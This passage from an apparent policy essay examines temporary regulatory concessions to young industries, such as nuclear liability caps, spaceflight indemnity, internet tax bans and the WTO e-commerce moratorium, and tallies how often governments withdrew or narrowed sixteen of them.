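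Reactor owners now pay for both layers of cover. Each site buys $500 million of private insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the average premium at about $1.5 million in 2025. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all the roughly 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. A $5 billion accident would leave them $4.5 billion to share, or about $47 million per reactor. They could spread this over two years, because the law limits each reactor's payments to about $25 million a year.

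The companies owe nothing beyond a total of about $16 billion. Environment America's *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* argues that taxpayers would have to cover the rest. However, the Act only commits Congress to consider further action, so victims might bear some of the loss themselves. They could not have insured their homes against it, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents, according to the NRC. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost more than $90 billion, according to Environment America, which is over five times the American cap. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, and no accident has reached the second layer.

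The value of the cap to the industry depends mainly on how likely a very large accident is. Suppose such an accident would cost $100 billion, which is $84 billion more than the companies would pay. If each reactor has a one in 100,000 chance of one each year, the cap is worth $840,000 per reactor per year, and if the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $8.4 million.

Published estimates vary even more than this. In 1990 the economists Dubin and Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the terms Congress had set in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes reworked that calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. Too few severe accidents have occurred to tell which estimate is right.

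The industry might need the cap even if the estimate is low, because an investor may care less about the average cost of accidents than about the small chance of losing the whole company. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* argued that companies developing new kinds of reactor needed certainty about liability. MasterResource, a free-market blog that opposes the subsidy, quotes an industry representative who welcomed a Senate proposal for a 20-year extension but said that 40 to 50 years, or a permanent law, would send a stronger signal.

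Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act by 40 years in a spending law of March 2024. Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, complains in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* that this happened "without a single hearing", although the Energy Department and the NRC had both sent Congress reports recommending renewal. The extension was the longest in the Act's history, and it went to an industry that had been selling electricity for more than sixty years. Supporters could still describe part of the industry as young, because the technology that needed help was now new reactor designs rather than the original ones.

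### Two concessions to spaceflight

The launch scheme also began as help for a new industry. SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification* explains that Congress agreed in 1988 to cover part of any claims by the public after an accident. A launch company must show that it can pay for the largest loss the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers probable, usually by buying insurance. The government pays claims above that amount up to a much higher limit, according to SpaceNews. If the FAA sets the company's share at $100 million and a rocket causes $400 million of damage, taxpayers pay $300 million.

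By 2004 supporters had a different reason for extending launch indemnification. Via Satellite's *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004) quotes one who cited "very stiff competition" from foreign launch providers. The satellite industry's trade association made a similar case in 2015, when the government had still never had to pay a claim, according to Via Satellite's *SIA Praises Congress for Extending Commercial Space Launch Indemnification* (2015). This argument applies even to a mature industry for as long as other governments offer the same cover, and those governments can make the same argument about the United States.

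Congress once seemed ready to examine the scheme. Resources' *Space Launch Risk Redux* describes a House plan to renew it for only one year and hold hearings during that year. The two renewals in 2013 and 2014 were fairly short, but the one in November 2015 lasted almost ten years.

The 2004 concession on passenger safety, known as the learning period, prevents the FAA from writing rules to protect people on board a commercial spacecraft. The FAA can still act against a design feature that has already caused a serious injury. Operators must tell passengers that the government has not certified the craft, and passengers fly at their own risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* explains that Congress wanted to let a "nascent" industry develop with fewer regulatory burdens.

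The industry is still small. According to the Government Accountability Office, 12 commercial space operations had people on board in 2023, up from four in 2018. The case for calling this industry young is therefore stronger than it is for nuclear power or internet access. But in an independent review, the research institute RAND had advised Congress to let the learning period end, even though much work remained on the industry's voluntary safety standards (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

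The main industry groups wanted an extension until the industry had matured and made more progress on those standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. The companies largely control how fast they write the standards, so this condition would let them delay the rules by working slowly. Tornell's argument about tariffs implies that an industry may stay unprepared if it expects this to win another extension. There is no direct evidence that the space companies deliberately worked slowly, and they may have had little experience to put into standards because there were so few flights.

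No rules would take effect automatically when the learning period ends. In 2023 the FAA expected to need about five years to publish a final rule. If the period ends on January 1, 2028, as the FAA's *Human Space Flight* still states, and the rulemaking takes five years, passengers will get their first federal safety rules around 2033. That would be 29 years after Congress ordered an eight-year pause. An advisory committee that the FAA set up in April 2023 could shorten the wait.

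### Internet access becomes permanently tax-free

States tax telephone and cable television bills, but the Internet Tax Freedom Act stopped them from introducing taxes on internet access fees. It also barred taxes that single out online commerce. States that already taxed access could continue under a grandfather clause.

The internet soon stopped being new. Census Bureau surveys found that 26 percent of American households used it at home in 1998 and 74 percent in 2013. As use grew, Congress did not always renew the ban automatically. According to The Tax Adviser (2015), the seven-year extension in 2007 followed months of hearings and debate on whether the ban should end, continue for a time or become permanent.

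In 2014 a House committee approved a permanent ban. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, argued against it in *Congress Should End, Not Extend, the Ban on State and Local Taxation*, urging Congress to let each state decide whether to tax internet access as it taxes other services. Congress passed several short extensions while the two chambers disagreed, then made the ban permanent in February 2016 as part of a trade law. The Senate vote was 75 to 20, according to The Tax Adviser.

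State governments lost the fight to tax internet access two years before they won the right to collect sales tax from online shops. They had organised lobbyists both times, but in the sales tax case they also had physical shops as allies and could go to court. Internet providers' competitors had less to gain from a tax on access, since many telephone and cable companies were selling access themselves. Voters would also have seen an access tax on their monthly bills.

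### Why the customs moratorium ended

In May 1998, trade ministers adopted a moratorium under which members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duty on downloads such as films, though a country can charge it on a film that arrives on a disc. The main aim was to help a "fledgling" sector grow, according to the *Fact Sheet* by Public Citizen, an American consumer group. Reuters' *Explainer-What is the World Trade Organization e-commerce moratorium?* (2026) notes that ministers originally meant the moratorium to be temporary.

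The moratorium lapsed in 1999 and 2003 because the conferences that should have renewed it collapsed over other matters. Jose explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) that opposition to the moratorium itself grew later, as trade moved online and several developing countries began to worry about lost tariff revenue. The industry's growth brought the concession under closer scrutiny, as one would expect if fading attention had been protecting it.

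In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block renewal of the WTO's moratorium on e-commerce tariffs. Members agreed to renew it, but wrote that it would expire by March 31, 2024 unless they extended it again. In 2024 they set its end at the next ministerial conference or March 31, 2026, whichever came first, and did not mention a further extension. The law firm White & Case, in *WTO Extends E-Commerce Tariff Moratorium as Broader Negotiations Continue*, warned that this could make another renewal harder. The change was partly in tone, because the 2017 text had also kept the practice only "until our next session" (quoted in eTrade for all's *WTO e-commerce Moratorium*).

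Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States had asked for a permanent moratorium but was willing to accept one that ran to the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two more years. The USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) reports that 164 members supported the longer extension. The WTO has 166 members and decides by consensus, so two objections were enough to block it. The moratorium expired because governments that wanted to renew it could not agree for how long. According to Jose, even India and South Africa had stopped insisting that it should end.

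In May, Türkiye said it would no longer oppose a temporary extension, but Brazil did not change its position (Geneva Watch, *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting*, 2026). In July, the EU was still calling for a return to a worldwide moratorium (EEAS, *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026*, 2026). The WTO's General Council met again in early October and took no decision (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

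Smaller groups of WTO members have meanwhile restored much of the concession among themselves. Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026) reports that 23 members, including the United States, Britain and Japan, have promised not to charge each other these duties. Another agreement, among 67 members, contains a permanent ban on such duties between them. Other members have blocked that agreement from becoming part of the WTO's rules, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

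Companies may notice little change for some time. Jose found that no member had ever charged such duties, probably more because they are hard to collect than because of the moratorium. Indonesia went furthest, by creating a tariff category for some digital goods. The WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, pointed out that countries had not rushed to charge duties after the 1999 lapse either, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals*.

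The moratorium differs from the four American concessions mainly in how many people had to agree to renew it. In Congress, supporters need a majority and can add an extension to a bill that has to pass, as happened when the annual defence bill extended both space concessions in December 2024, whereas at the WTO every member must agree. Several economists had suggested that only an outside constraint could make a deadline credible. The consensus rule worked like one, though almost nobody had asked for the result.

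### Research on sunset clauses

The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that an expiry date requires a law's supporters to get a bill through Congress to keep it, instead of requiring its opponents to get one through to repeal it. He thought the case for temporary laws was strongest when legislators know little about a new problem, because they can act in stages and correct the law as they learn. Advocates of expiry dates for AI measures make much the same argument.

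The argument depends on legislators using the time to learn. A ban on safety rules produces little information unless somebody collects it, and legislators can renew the ban inside a long spending bill without reading what was collected. Mill preferred annual grants for young industries because he thought legislatures would find them easier to end, but legislators can also renew a grant each year out of habit.

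Congress gives many tax breaks an expiry date and then repeatedly extends them, a practice the tax scholar Rebecca Kysar described in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006). A short term makes a tax break look cheap because the official forecast counts its cost only until it expires. Each deadline also gives legislators another chance to collect campaign contributions from the companies that benefit. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for research spending in 1981, extended it sixteen times and made it permanent in 2015.

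Kysar's point makes Coate and Morris's sunk-investment model more pessimistic, because a legislator who expects a contribution at every renewal has a reason to keep renewing the concession without making it permanent. The 40-year extension of Price-Anderson and the permanent tax ban do not fit this pattern, since they eliminated most or all of the later deadlines. Companies that can win a permanent concession would rather not pay for a renewal every few years.

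American states have tried compulsory reviews on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which state agencies would close on a set date unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. The political scientist Richard Kearney reported that 36 states had adopted such laws by 1990 and about a dozen had repealed or suspended them. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and most of the agencies that closed were minor. Kearney found that changes to how the surviving agencies worked brought more benefit than the closures.

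Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent staff. Its Sunset Advisory Commission reviews about 130 agencies, usually every twelve years. Since 1977 the legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged some 50 others, so roughly one in ten of perhaps 450 reviews ended in abolition. Legislators have a stronger reason to close an agency than to end a regulatory concession, because closing an agency saves its budget. But reviews by a dedicated staff have clearly ended more programmes than the bare deadlines in the table.

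### What legislators can demand for a renewal

Congress may get something in return for renewals, which a count of them doesn't show. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a paper on the Department of Energy's website that sets out the scheme's benefits, says that every extension increased public protection. The history of the liability cap broadly supports this.

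In 1975 Congress made reactor owners promise $5 million per reactor towards the cost of any large accident. As more reactors opened, these promises replaced the government's $500 million, and by 1982 taxpayers no longer funded any of the coverage under the liability cap for commercial plants. The cap was about $700 million in 1987, but it would have needed to be about $2.3 billion to keep up with inflation since 1957, when it was $560 million. The 1988 renewal raised each reactor's maximum payment to $63 million and the total to about $7 billion. In 2005 Congress raised the maximum payment again, to $95.8 million, with later adjustments for inflation.

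Congress made each of these changes when the industry needed an extension, though it could have made them at any time. The cap is still a concession, but a much narrower one than in 1957, because reactor owners now pay for cover that taxpayers once provided for a small annual fee. The 2024 renewal kept the domestic formula and set the next deadline four decades away. If a future Congress thinks $16 billion is too little, it will have to act without the pressure that an approaching expiry date puts on the industry.

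Renewals can also enlarge a concession. The 2001 extension of the internet tax ban changed only the expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015). But in 2004 and 2007 Congress rewrote the definition of internet access, in part to stop states from taxing the telephone lines that carried it. The permanent law of 2016 also ended the grandfather clause from mid-2020, so states that had taxed access since before 1998 could no longer do so. Internet providers had wide support in both parties and did not have to offer much in return, whereas the reactor owners needed new protection for future plants and accepted higher payments to get it.

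### Sales limits in place of dates

An expiry date is a poor measure of an industry's maturity, because the legislature has to guess years in advance when the industry will be able to manage without help. It can instead end the help when sales reach a set figure. The best-known examples are subsidies for electric cars. They can illustrate how such a limit works, but because they are subsidies, they can't show how often governments end regulatory concessions.

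From 2009 the United States offered buyers of electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500, which shrank for a manufacturer's buyers after it had sold 200,000 of the cars in the country. Tesla reached that number in July 2018. Its buyers kept the full credit until the end of the year, then received $3,750 for six months, $1,875 for another six and nothing from January 2020. These reductions took effect automatically, without a new vote in Congress. General Motors reached the limit a few months after Tesla. Both companies lobbied to raise it, but a bill to do so failed in 2019.

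The sales limit applied to each company separately, so the companies that had done most to build the market lost help first. A buyer could still get $7,500 for a car from a large foreign manufacturer that had sold few electric ones, but nothing for a Tesla. An industry-wide limit would have avoided this, though early companies could then have used up the help before newcomers arrived. In August 2022, after the trigger had operated for about four years, Congress abolished the limit and, from 2023, gave the credit an expiry date at the end of 2032. A later Congress ended it in September 2025, more than seven years before that date.

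Norway set a limit on its tax benefits for electric cars, but ending them required a new decision. The cars were exempt from the 25 percent value added tax and the heavy tax on new cars. In 2012 the main parties in parliament agreed to keep these benefits until the end of 2017 or until the country had 50,000 zero-emission cars. Norway reached that number in April 2015, but the government preferred to wait, so the benefits continued. The government later extended the tax exemption to the end of 2022.

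Parliament then withdrew the exemption in stages. From January 2023 buyers paid value added tax on the part of the price above 500,000 kroner, and from 2026 on the part above 300,000. On a car that cost 600,000 kroner before tax, the tax rose from nothing to 25,000 kroner and then to 75,000, half the full rate of 150,000. By 2025 more than nine in ten new cars in Norway were electric. Parliament had missed its original limit by almost eight years, but the gradual increase gave buyers and dealers no single deadline to oppose, and the cars no longer needed much help to sell.

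## Concessions that were withdrawn, and the tally of all cases

People still argue about most of the concessions described so far, so a count also needs some that ended and are no longer debated, such as a limit on what airlines owed crash victims and a short-lived exemption for hobby drones.

### Airline liability, 1929 to 2003

In 1929 delegates from about two dozen countries met in Warsaw to write common rules for international flights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *El Al v. Tsui Yuan Tseng* quotes the Supreme Court as saying that one aim was to help the "fledgling commercial aviation industry" grow. Flying was dangerous, and *Warsaw Convention System* describes a fear that large damages awards in national courts would harm the infant industry.

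The Warsaw Convention also benefited passengers. Airlines had commonly made them sign away the right to sue, and courts often enforced these waivers. The Convention banned the waivers and presumed the airline liable unless it could prove that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the harm. In return, it capped damages for a death or injury at 125,000 francs, then about $4,900. *The Time Has Come* (2023), an article on a law firm's website, notes that victims could sue in only four jurisdictions, which might not include the one where they lived. Even so, a passenger in 1929 might have done worse without the treaty. The cap became a bigger concession to airlines as incomes rose and ordinary accident law grew more generous.

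Governments took decades to change the Warsaw Convention's limit on airline liability. The U.S. Senate's *Convention for International Carriage by Air* (2000) puts the original limit at about $8,300 in later dollars. A 1955 agreement doubled this to $16,600, but American consumer prices had also doubled since the United States joined in 1934, so the increase little more than restored the limit's old value. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention. It stayed after airlines serving the country agreed to pay up to $75,000 in proven damages, whether or not they had been negligent. That sum would have had to rise to about $370,000 by 1997 to keep up with inflation.

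Diplomats then proposed a limit of about $100,000 that would have applied even in cases of wilful misconduct by the airline. The Senate did not approve it, largely because of concerns about accepting any limit. Italy's Constitutional Court ruled the existing limits unconstitutional in 1985, according to the American Bar Association's *An Overview of the Montreal Convention of 1999*. The airlines gave up the cap themselves, in agreements that American regulators approved in 1997. By June 2000, 122 airlines, making up more than 90 percent of the industry, had signed the main agreement.

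A new treaty, signed in Montreal in 1999, removed the cap. An airline must pay about the first $135,000 of proven damages even if it was not at fault. It can avoid paying the rest only by proving that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely responsible. The treaty took effect on November 4, 2003, according to *Montreal Convention*, 74 years after the delegates met in Warsaw.

Disagreement among governments ended the WTO's customs moratorium but kept the Warsaw cap alive, because the cap had no expiry date.

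### Hobby drones, 2012 to 2018

Congress withdrew an exemption for model aircraft hobbyists after only six years. Section 336 of a 2012 aviation law barred the FAA from writing rules for aircraft flown as a hobby under a national association's safety guidelines. The law firm Wiley explains in *House Passes FAA Reauthorization Bill* that Congress had in mind a small community that had flown model aircraft for decades. Congress wanted to spare them the rules the agency was preparing for the new drone market. This was almost the reverse of the infant-industry argument, because the hobby was old and already policed itself.

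Shops then sold large numbers of cheap camera drones. Many buyers assumed the exemption covered them but did not follow the association's procedures. The FAA began requiring owners to register in 2015, but in May 2017 a federal appeals court held in Taylor v. Huerta that Section 336 barred the requirement for model aircraft. Congress restored it that December. The FAA still could not require hobby drones to broadcast their identity in flight, and it pressed for the repeal of Section 336, as DroneLife (2018) reported.

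The hobbyists' court victory exposed a gap in the FAA's powers, which Congress closed by repealing the section on October 5, 2018. A new exception lets people fly for recreation without the agency's certification, but within limits (FAA, 2019). The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the hobbyists' association, described the bill as the result of "closed-door negotiations". Its members have had to comply with the identification rule since March 2024.

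### Steamboats before and after federal inspection

American steamboats never received a formal concession, because in their early decades there was no federal safety law to exempt them from. Robert Fulton's first commercial boat ran in 1807. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective, because each applied only to travel within one state.

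Congress acted after some boiler explosions but not others. An explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, but a bill to investigate high-pressure boilers failed. Another near Memphis killed about 60 in 1830 and led the government to pay for experiments on why boilers burst. In April 1838 the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety inspection law that July.

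The law was weak. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi 1994) explains that the law gave inspectors no criteria to apply, and that their only income from the work was the $5 boat owners paid them per inspection. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* adds that local judges had trouble finding people who understood steamboats but had no financial interest in building them.

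Congress tried again in August 1852, 33 days after at least 70 people died in the wreck of the Henry Clay on the Hudson. *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths in seven explosions during the eight months before the new law. The rates in Langlois and colleagues' paper imply only about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the larger number may include other waters or other kinds of accident. Inspectors now had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and they also licensed pilots and engineers.

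Langlois and colleagues found that explosions on the western rivers fell from about 24 per billion person-miles in 1838 to about 6 in 1851, but they detected no effect of the 1838 law. Boilermakers were improving their designs, and a new pump kept boilers filled while a boat stood at the dock. The 1852 law did lower the rate, which averaged about 2.4 from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 6.4 that the earlier trend predicted. Some of that gap could reflect the new pump, which spread at about the same time.

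Western boat owners had wanted the inspection system changed, partly so that the government would pay for it. In the law that finally made steamboats safer, Congress also gave the owners a small concession on liability by dropping, at their urging, an 1838 rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

### Did nineteenth-century courts subsidise industry?

Some historians believe that judges gave a much larger concession to almost every new industry. In *The Transformation of American Law, 1780-1860*, Horwitz (1977) argued that courts reshaped the law to favour economic growth. He argued that judges in accident cases moved from strict liability, under which people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful, to a weak form of negligence, under which they pay only if they were careless. He called the general pattern a "subsidy through legal change" that placed the burden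 of development on the weakest people.

The law professor Gary Schwartz tested the claim by reading every nineteenth-century accident opinion from the highest courts of New Hampshire and California, and later every one up to 1860 from South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* (Rabin 2002) summarises the results. Schwartz found no general rule of strict liability for judges to abandon. Courts applied negligence firmly against industry and were reluctant to dismiss claims on the grounds that the victim had also been careless. Railway passengers received even stronger protection.

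Injured workers were a clear exception. Courts held that these workers had accepted the normal dangers of the job, including the carelessness of fellow workers. Schwartz suggests that judges felt little sympathy for railway workers. Rabin finds this explanation strained, since the same defences applied in other industries, and thinks judges saw the injuries as part of a bargain over wages.

Rabin accepts most of Schwartz's reading but points out that published opinions omit claims nobody thought worth bringing. For example, a person hurt by a defective saw usually had no claim against a manufacturer who had not sold it to them directly. In *Twice-Told Tales* (2002), the economist Jenny Wahl criticizes Horwitz on different grounds. She argues that he failed to establish what the law had been before, or that judges shared an intention to change it, and that efficiency explains the cases better.

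Schwartz has the better evidence on passengers and strangers, who could generally recover damages from a careless railway. Horwitz's view is strongest for workers, whose position improved substantially only when states adopted workers' compensation laws in the 1910s. But the earlier rule limiting workers' claims covered employers of every kind, so it was not a concession to one industry and does not belong in the count.

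### Sixteen concessions compared

The years in the table run from the start of each concession to the outcome shown, or to 2026 if the concession is still in force. Short lapses that governments later reversed do not count as outcomes.

| Concession | Start | Stated reason | First formal review | Outcome | Years | Who forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw cap on airline liability | 1929 | Large claims could ruin new airlines | 1955 | Withdrawn 2003 | 74 | US government, then the airlines |
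| Sales tax exemption for remote sellers | 1967 | Local tax rules varied too much | 1992 | Withdrawn 2018 | 51 | States, through the Supreme Court |
| Customs moratorium | 1998 | To encourage early digital trade | 2001 | Withdrawn 2026 | 28 | Brazil and Türkiye |
| Hobby drones | 2012 | An established hobby did not need new rules | 2017 | Withdrawn 2018 | 6 | FAA, through Congress |
| Price-Anderson Act | 1957 | Companies would not build reactors without it | 1965 | Narrowed 1975 | 18 | Congress, at a renewal |
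| Section 230 | 1996 | To allow moderation and keep the market free | 1997 | Narrowed 2018 | 22 | Trafficking victims and their supporters |
| US self-regulation of tracking | 1997 | Rules would soon be outdated | 2018 | Narrowed 2018, by states | 21 | A Californian ballot campaign |
| Internet telephony | By 1999 | Regulators had not decided how to classify it | 2004 | Narrowed 2004 | About 5 | Telephone companies and police |
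| EU hosting exemption | 2000 | Differing national laws hindered online services | 2019 | Narrowed 2019 | 19 | Copyright owners |
| Laboratory tests | 1976 | Tests were few and simple | 2014 | Kept | 50 | No change |
| Access-charge exemption | 1983 | Sudden charges could ruin data companies | 1987 | Kept, little needed after 2011 | 28 | No change |
| Launch indemnity | 1988 | To help a launch industry emerge | 1992 | Kept | 38 | No change |
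| Voluntary review of engineered foods | 1992 | They did not differ meaningfully from other foods | 2000 | Kept | 34 | No change |
| Copyright safe harbor | 1998 | Unclear liability could discourage investment | None found | Kept | 28 | No change |
| Ban on internet access taxes | 1998 | New taxes could hold back the internet | 2001 | Kept, now permanent | 28 | No change |
| Bar on spaceflight passenger rules | 2004 | To give a new industry time to develop | 2012 | Kept | 22 | No change |

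Authorities withdrew four of the 16 concessions, narrowed five and kept seven. They formally reviewed all of them except the copyright safe harbor. That exception is open to dispute, because appeals courts have often interpreted the safe harbor's conditions, and those rulings could be counted as reviews.

The first review of a concession came after a median of 8 years. The median was 4 years for the five concessions with an expiry date and 13.5 years for the ten others that had a review. Governments narrowed or withdrew nine concessions, after a median of 21 years. Of these, only those for internet telephony and hobby drones changed within a decade.

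Congress repealed one of the sixteen concessions outright, a concession to hobbyists. The Supreme Court ended the sales tax exemption, and the customs moratorium ended because governments could not agree to extend it. Airlines had already abandoned the Warsaw Convention's cap on their liability before governments replaced it.

### How far the counts depend on the choice of cases

These cases are not a random sample, so the percentages do not estimate how often concessions end in general. Most are included because people have studied them. The Warsaw cap and hobby drones are included because they ended, which raises the share of concessions that ended. Of the other 14 concessions, governments narrowed or withdrew seven.

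Two more of the changes are doubtful, because WTO members may yet revive the customs moratorium and no federal law has narrowed the freedom to track adults. Excluding these two cases as well leaves only five changes among 12 concessions, and one of the five was a withdrawal. A reader could instead exclude only two cases from the full list: the access-charge exemption, because it stopped mattering, and the spaceflight bar, because that industry is still young. That leaves nine changes among 14 concessions. The share that changed therefore ranges from about two-fifths to just under two-thirds.

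Only seven of the 16 concessions were officially justified mainly on the grounds that an industry was new or could not bear the ordinary rule. These were the Warsaw cap, Price-Anderson, the access-charge exemption, launch indemnity, the spaceflight bar, the access tax ban and the customs moratorium. Governments changed three of these seven and six of the other nine. The difference is too small to prove anything, but it does not support the idea that concessions justified by an industry's youth are especially likely to end when the industry matures.

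The sixteen concessions were in force for a combined total of about 570 years, and governments withdrew them at a rate of about 0.7 percent a year, or 0.4 percent without the Warsaw cap and hobby drones. The narrowly approved ballot measures that Freitas-Groff studied disappeared at a little over 0.2 percent a year. Concessions may be somewhat easier to end than ordinary state laws, though choosing two or three cases differently would eliminate the difference.

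### What went with change

The next table counts how many concessions governments narrowed or withdrew, with and without each of five features.

| Feature | Changed, with the feature | Changed, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or a scandal drew attention to the concession | 3 of 6 | 6 of 10 |
| Companies or public bodies lost money or powers because of it | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| It cost governments tax or customs revenue | 2 of 3 | 7 of 13 |
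| Judges had created or widened it, and could cut it back alone | 2 of 3 | 7 of 13 |
| The leading companies or users could give it up cheaply | 5 of 6 | 4 of 10 |

Some of these classifications required judgement, and they were made with the outcomes already known. Reclassifying a single concession would erase the difference for any feature except the last.

Disasters ended concessions less reliably than the steamboat story might suggest. Section 230 was changed after trafficking on Backpage, the treatment of internet telephony after a shooting in Houston, and the Warsaw cap after air crashes. But the Theranos scandal did not end the leniency towards laboratory tests, and the StarLink affair produced only a proposed rule on engineered food. A Virgin Galactic spacecraft broke up in 2014, killing a test pilot, and Congress extended the bar on passenger-safety rules the next year. When a disaster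 did lead to a new rule, the rule often covered only the harm in the news, such as trafficking or failed emergency calls.

Three of the four withdrawn concessions had organised opponents, but organised opponents also failed to end the concessions on copyright, access charges and internet access taxes. Results were also mixed where governments had lost revenue, since states recovered their sales tax but not the power to tax internet access.

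Courts ended the sales tax exemption and narrowed Section 230, but they also upheld the policy on engineered food and stopped regulators from acting on laboratory tests and hobby drones. Legislators who rely on judges to correct a concession therefore cannot know whether the judges will limit it or protect it.

The withdrawn concessions differ from the others most clearly in how little their beneficiaries stood to lose. In the four cases, Amazon was already collecting sales tax everywhere that had one, most airlines had waived the Warsaw cap, no country had ever charged the customs duties that the moratorium forbade, and many hobbyists already followed a safety code. Governments did not withdraw any concession on which large companies still relied, though they narrowed four (Section 230, the EU hosting exemption, Price-Anderson and web tracking). This pattern is roughly what Coate and Morris's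 model of sunk investment predicts. The exception is engineered food, where a compulsory notice would have cost established companies little, but the FDA still did not require it.

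## Natural experiments on whether young industries needed the help

An industry that received a concession may have grown because of it, or it may have grown anyway while other people bore the cost. Counting how often governments change concessions does not show which happened. Researchers can sometimes find out from a natural experiment, in which an accident of law or history lets them compare similar groups that were treated differently. Several such studies found large effects, though few looked at an industry that was both young and fragile.

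### Suppliers who left because of lawsuits

In the 1980s the American company Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints. The joints began to break up inside patients, and in June 1990 Vitek went bankrupt, facing a large number of lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, which had earned the company a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. To cover that cost, DuPont would have had to charge hundreds of dollars for each five cents' worth of polymer.

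Patients were also suing the companies that supplied silicone for breast implants. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, including pacemakers and heart valves. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, used this episode to measure how fear of lawsuits affects invention. They compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because the failures themselves might have discouraged inventors in those fields. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to patents for the other devices. The fall was larger among American firms than among foreign firms, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad. Hospital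 records showed no significant drop in implant operations, so patients' loss of confidence probably doesn't explain the result.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which shields suppliers of implant materials from liability if they take no part in designing or making the implant and their material is not defective. Implant patents recovered within four or five years. Galasso and Luo call this evidence "only suggestive", because implant makers had also found other suppliers and offered stronger guarantees to those that stayed. Patenting did not later rise above its earlier trend to make up for the decline, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed.

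DuPont's victories show that suppliers already had a good defence. The Act mainly gave them a way to have a case dismissed early, much like the protection from trial that Meta sought under Section 230. Suppliers would still have had reason to leave after the implant industry grew, since implants brought in a tiny share of a chemical company's revenue. An expiry date based on the industry's maturity would therefore have been a mistake. But the shield may leave patients with only a claim against a bankrupt manufacturer.

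The result does not mean that lawsuits usually discourage invention, because liability creates demand for safer products as well as making risky ones more expensive. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Galasso and Luo had also found that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. They expect liability to do the most damage where a few large suppliers serve many small, risky customers and the harm is hard to predict, and they name AI and robotics as possible examples.

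### Aircraft that outlived their makers' liability

Makers of small aircraft faced lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. Cessna, Beech and Piper had been in business since around 1930, so the industry was not young. Annual shipments of small aircraft by American manufacturers fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. That year Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once the planes were 18 years old.

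Shipments had tripled to 2,816 by 2000, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The experts GAO consulted rated the Act as the most important reason for the recovery in manufacturing, but also credited the strong economy and a new system that let companies buy shares in a business aircraft. The Act may well have rescued the manufacturers, but production was still less than a sixth of its 1978 level, and the price of a new piston-engined aircraft had risen by 25 percent after inflation.

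The Act also gave researchers an unusual chance to study safety. When an aircraft turns 18, its owner loses the right to sue the maker. The maker cannot redesign an aircraft it has already built, so any sudden change in accidents at that age probably comes from the owner or pilot. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) studied a sample of American aircraft between 1982 and 2003 and found that losing the right to sue reduced an aircraft's yearly chance of an accident by about 11 percent.

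The estimated effect was nearly the same for the sudden change in 1994 as for aircraft that reached 18 in later years. A test that assumed Congress had passed the law in 1987 showed no effect, as it should have. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft suggested a fall of about 15 percent, though this was not statistically significant. Tabarrok gives the published estimate as 13.6 percent in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

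Owners who could no longer sue had more reason to avoid a crash. They retired old aircraft sooner, flew less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Part of the gain in safety therefore came from owners giving up flights they had presumably wanted to make.

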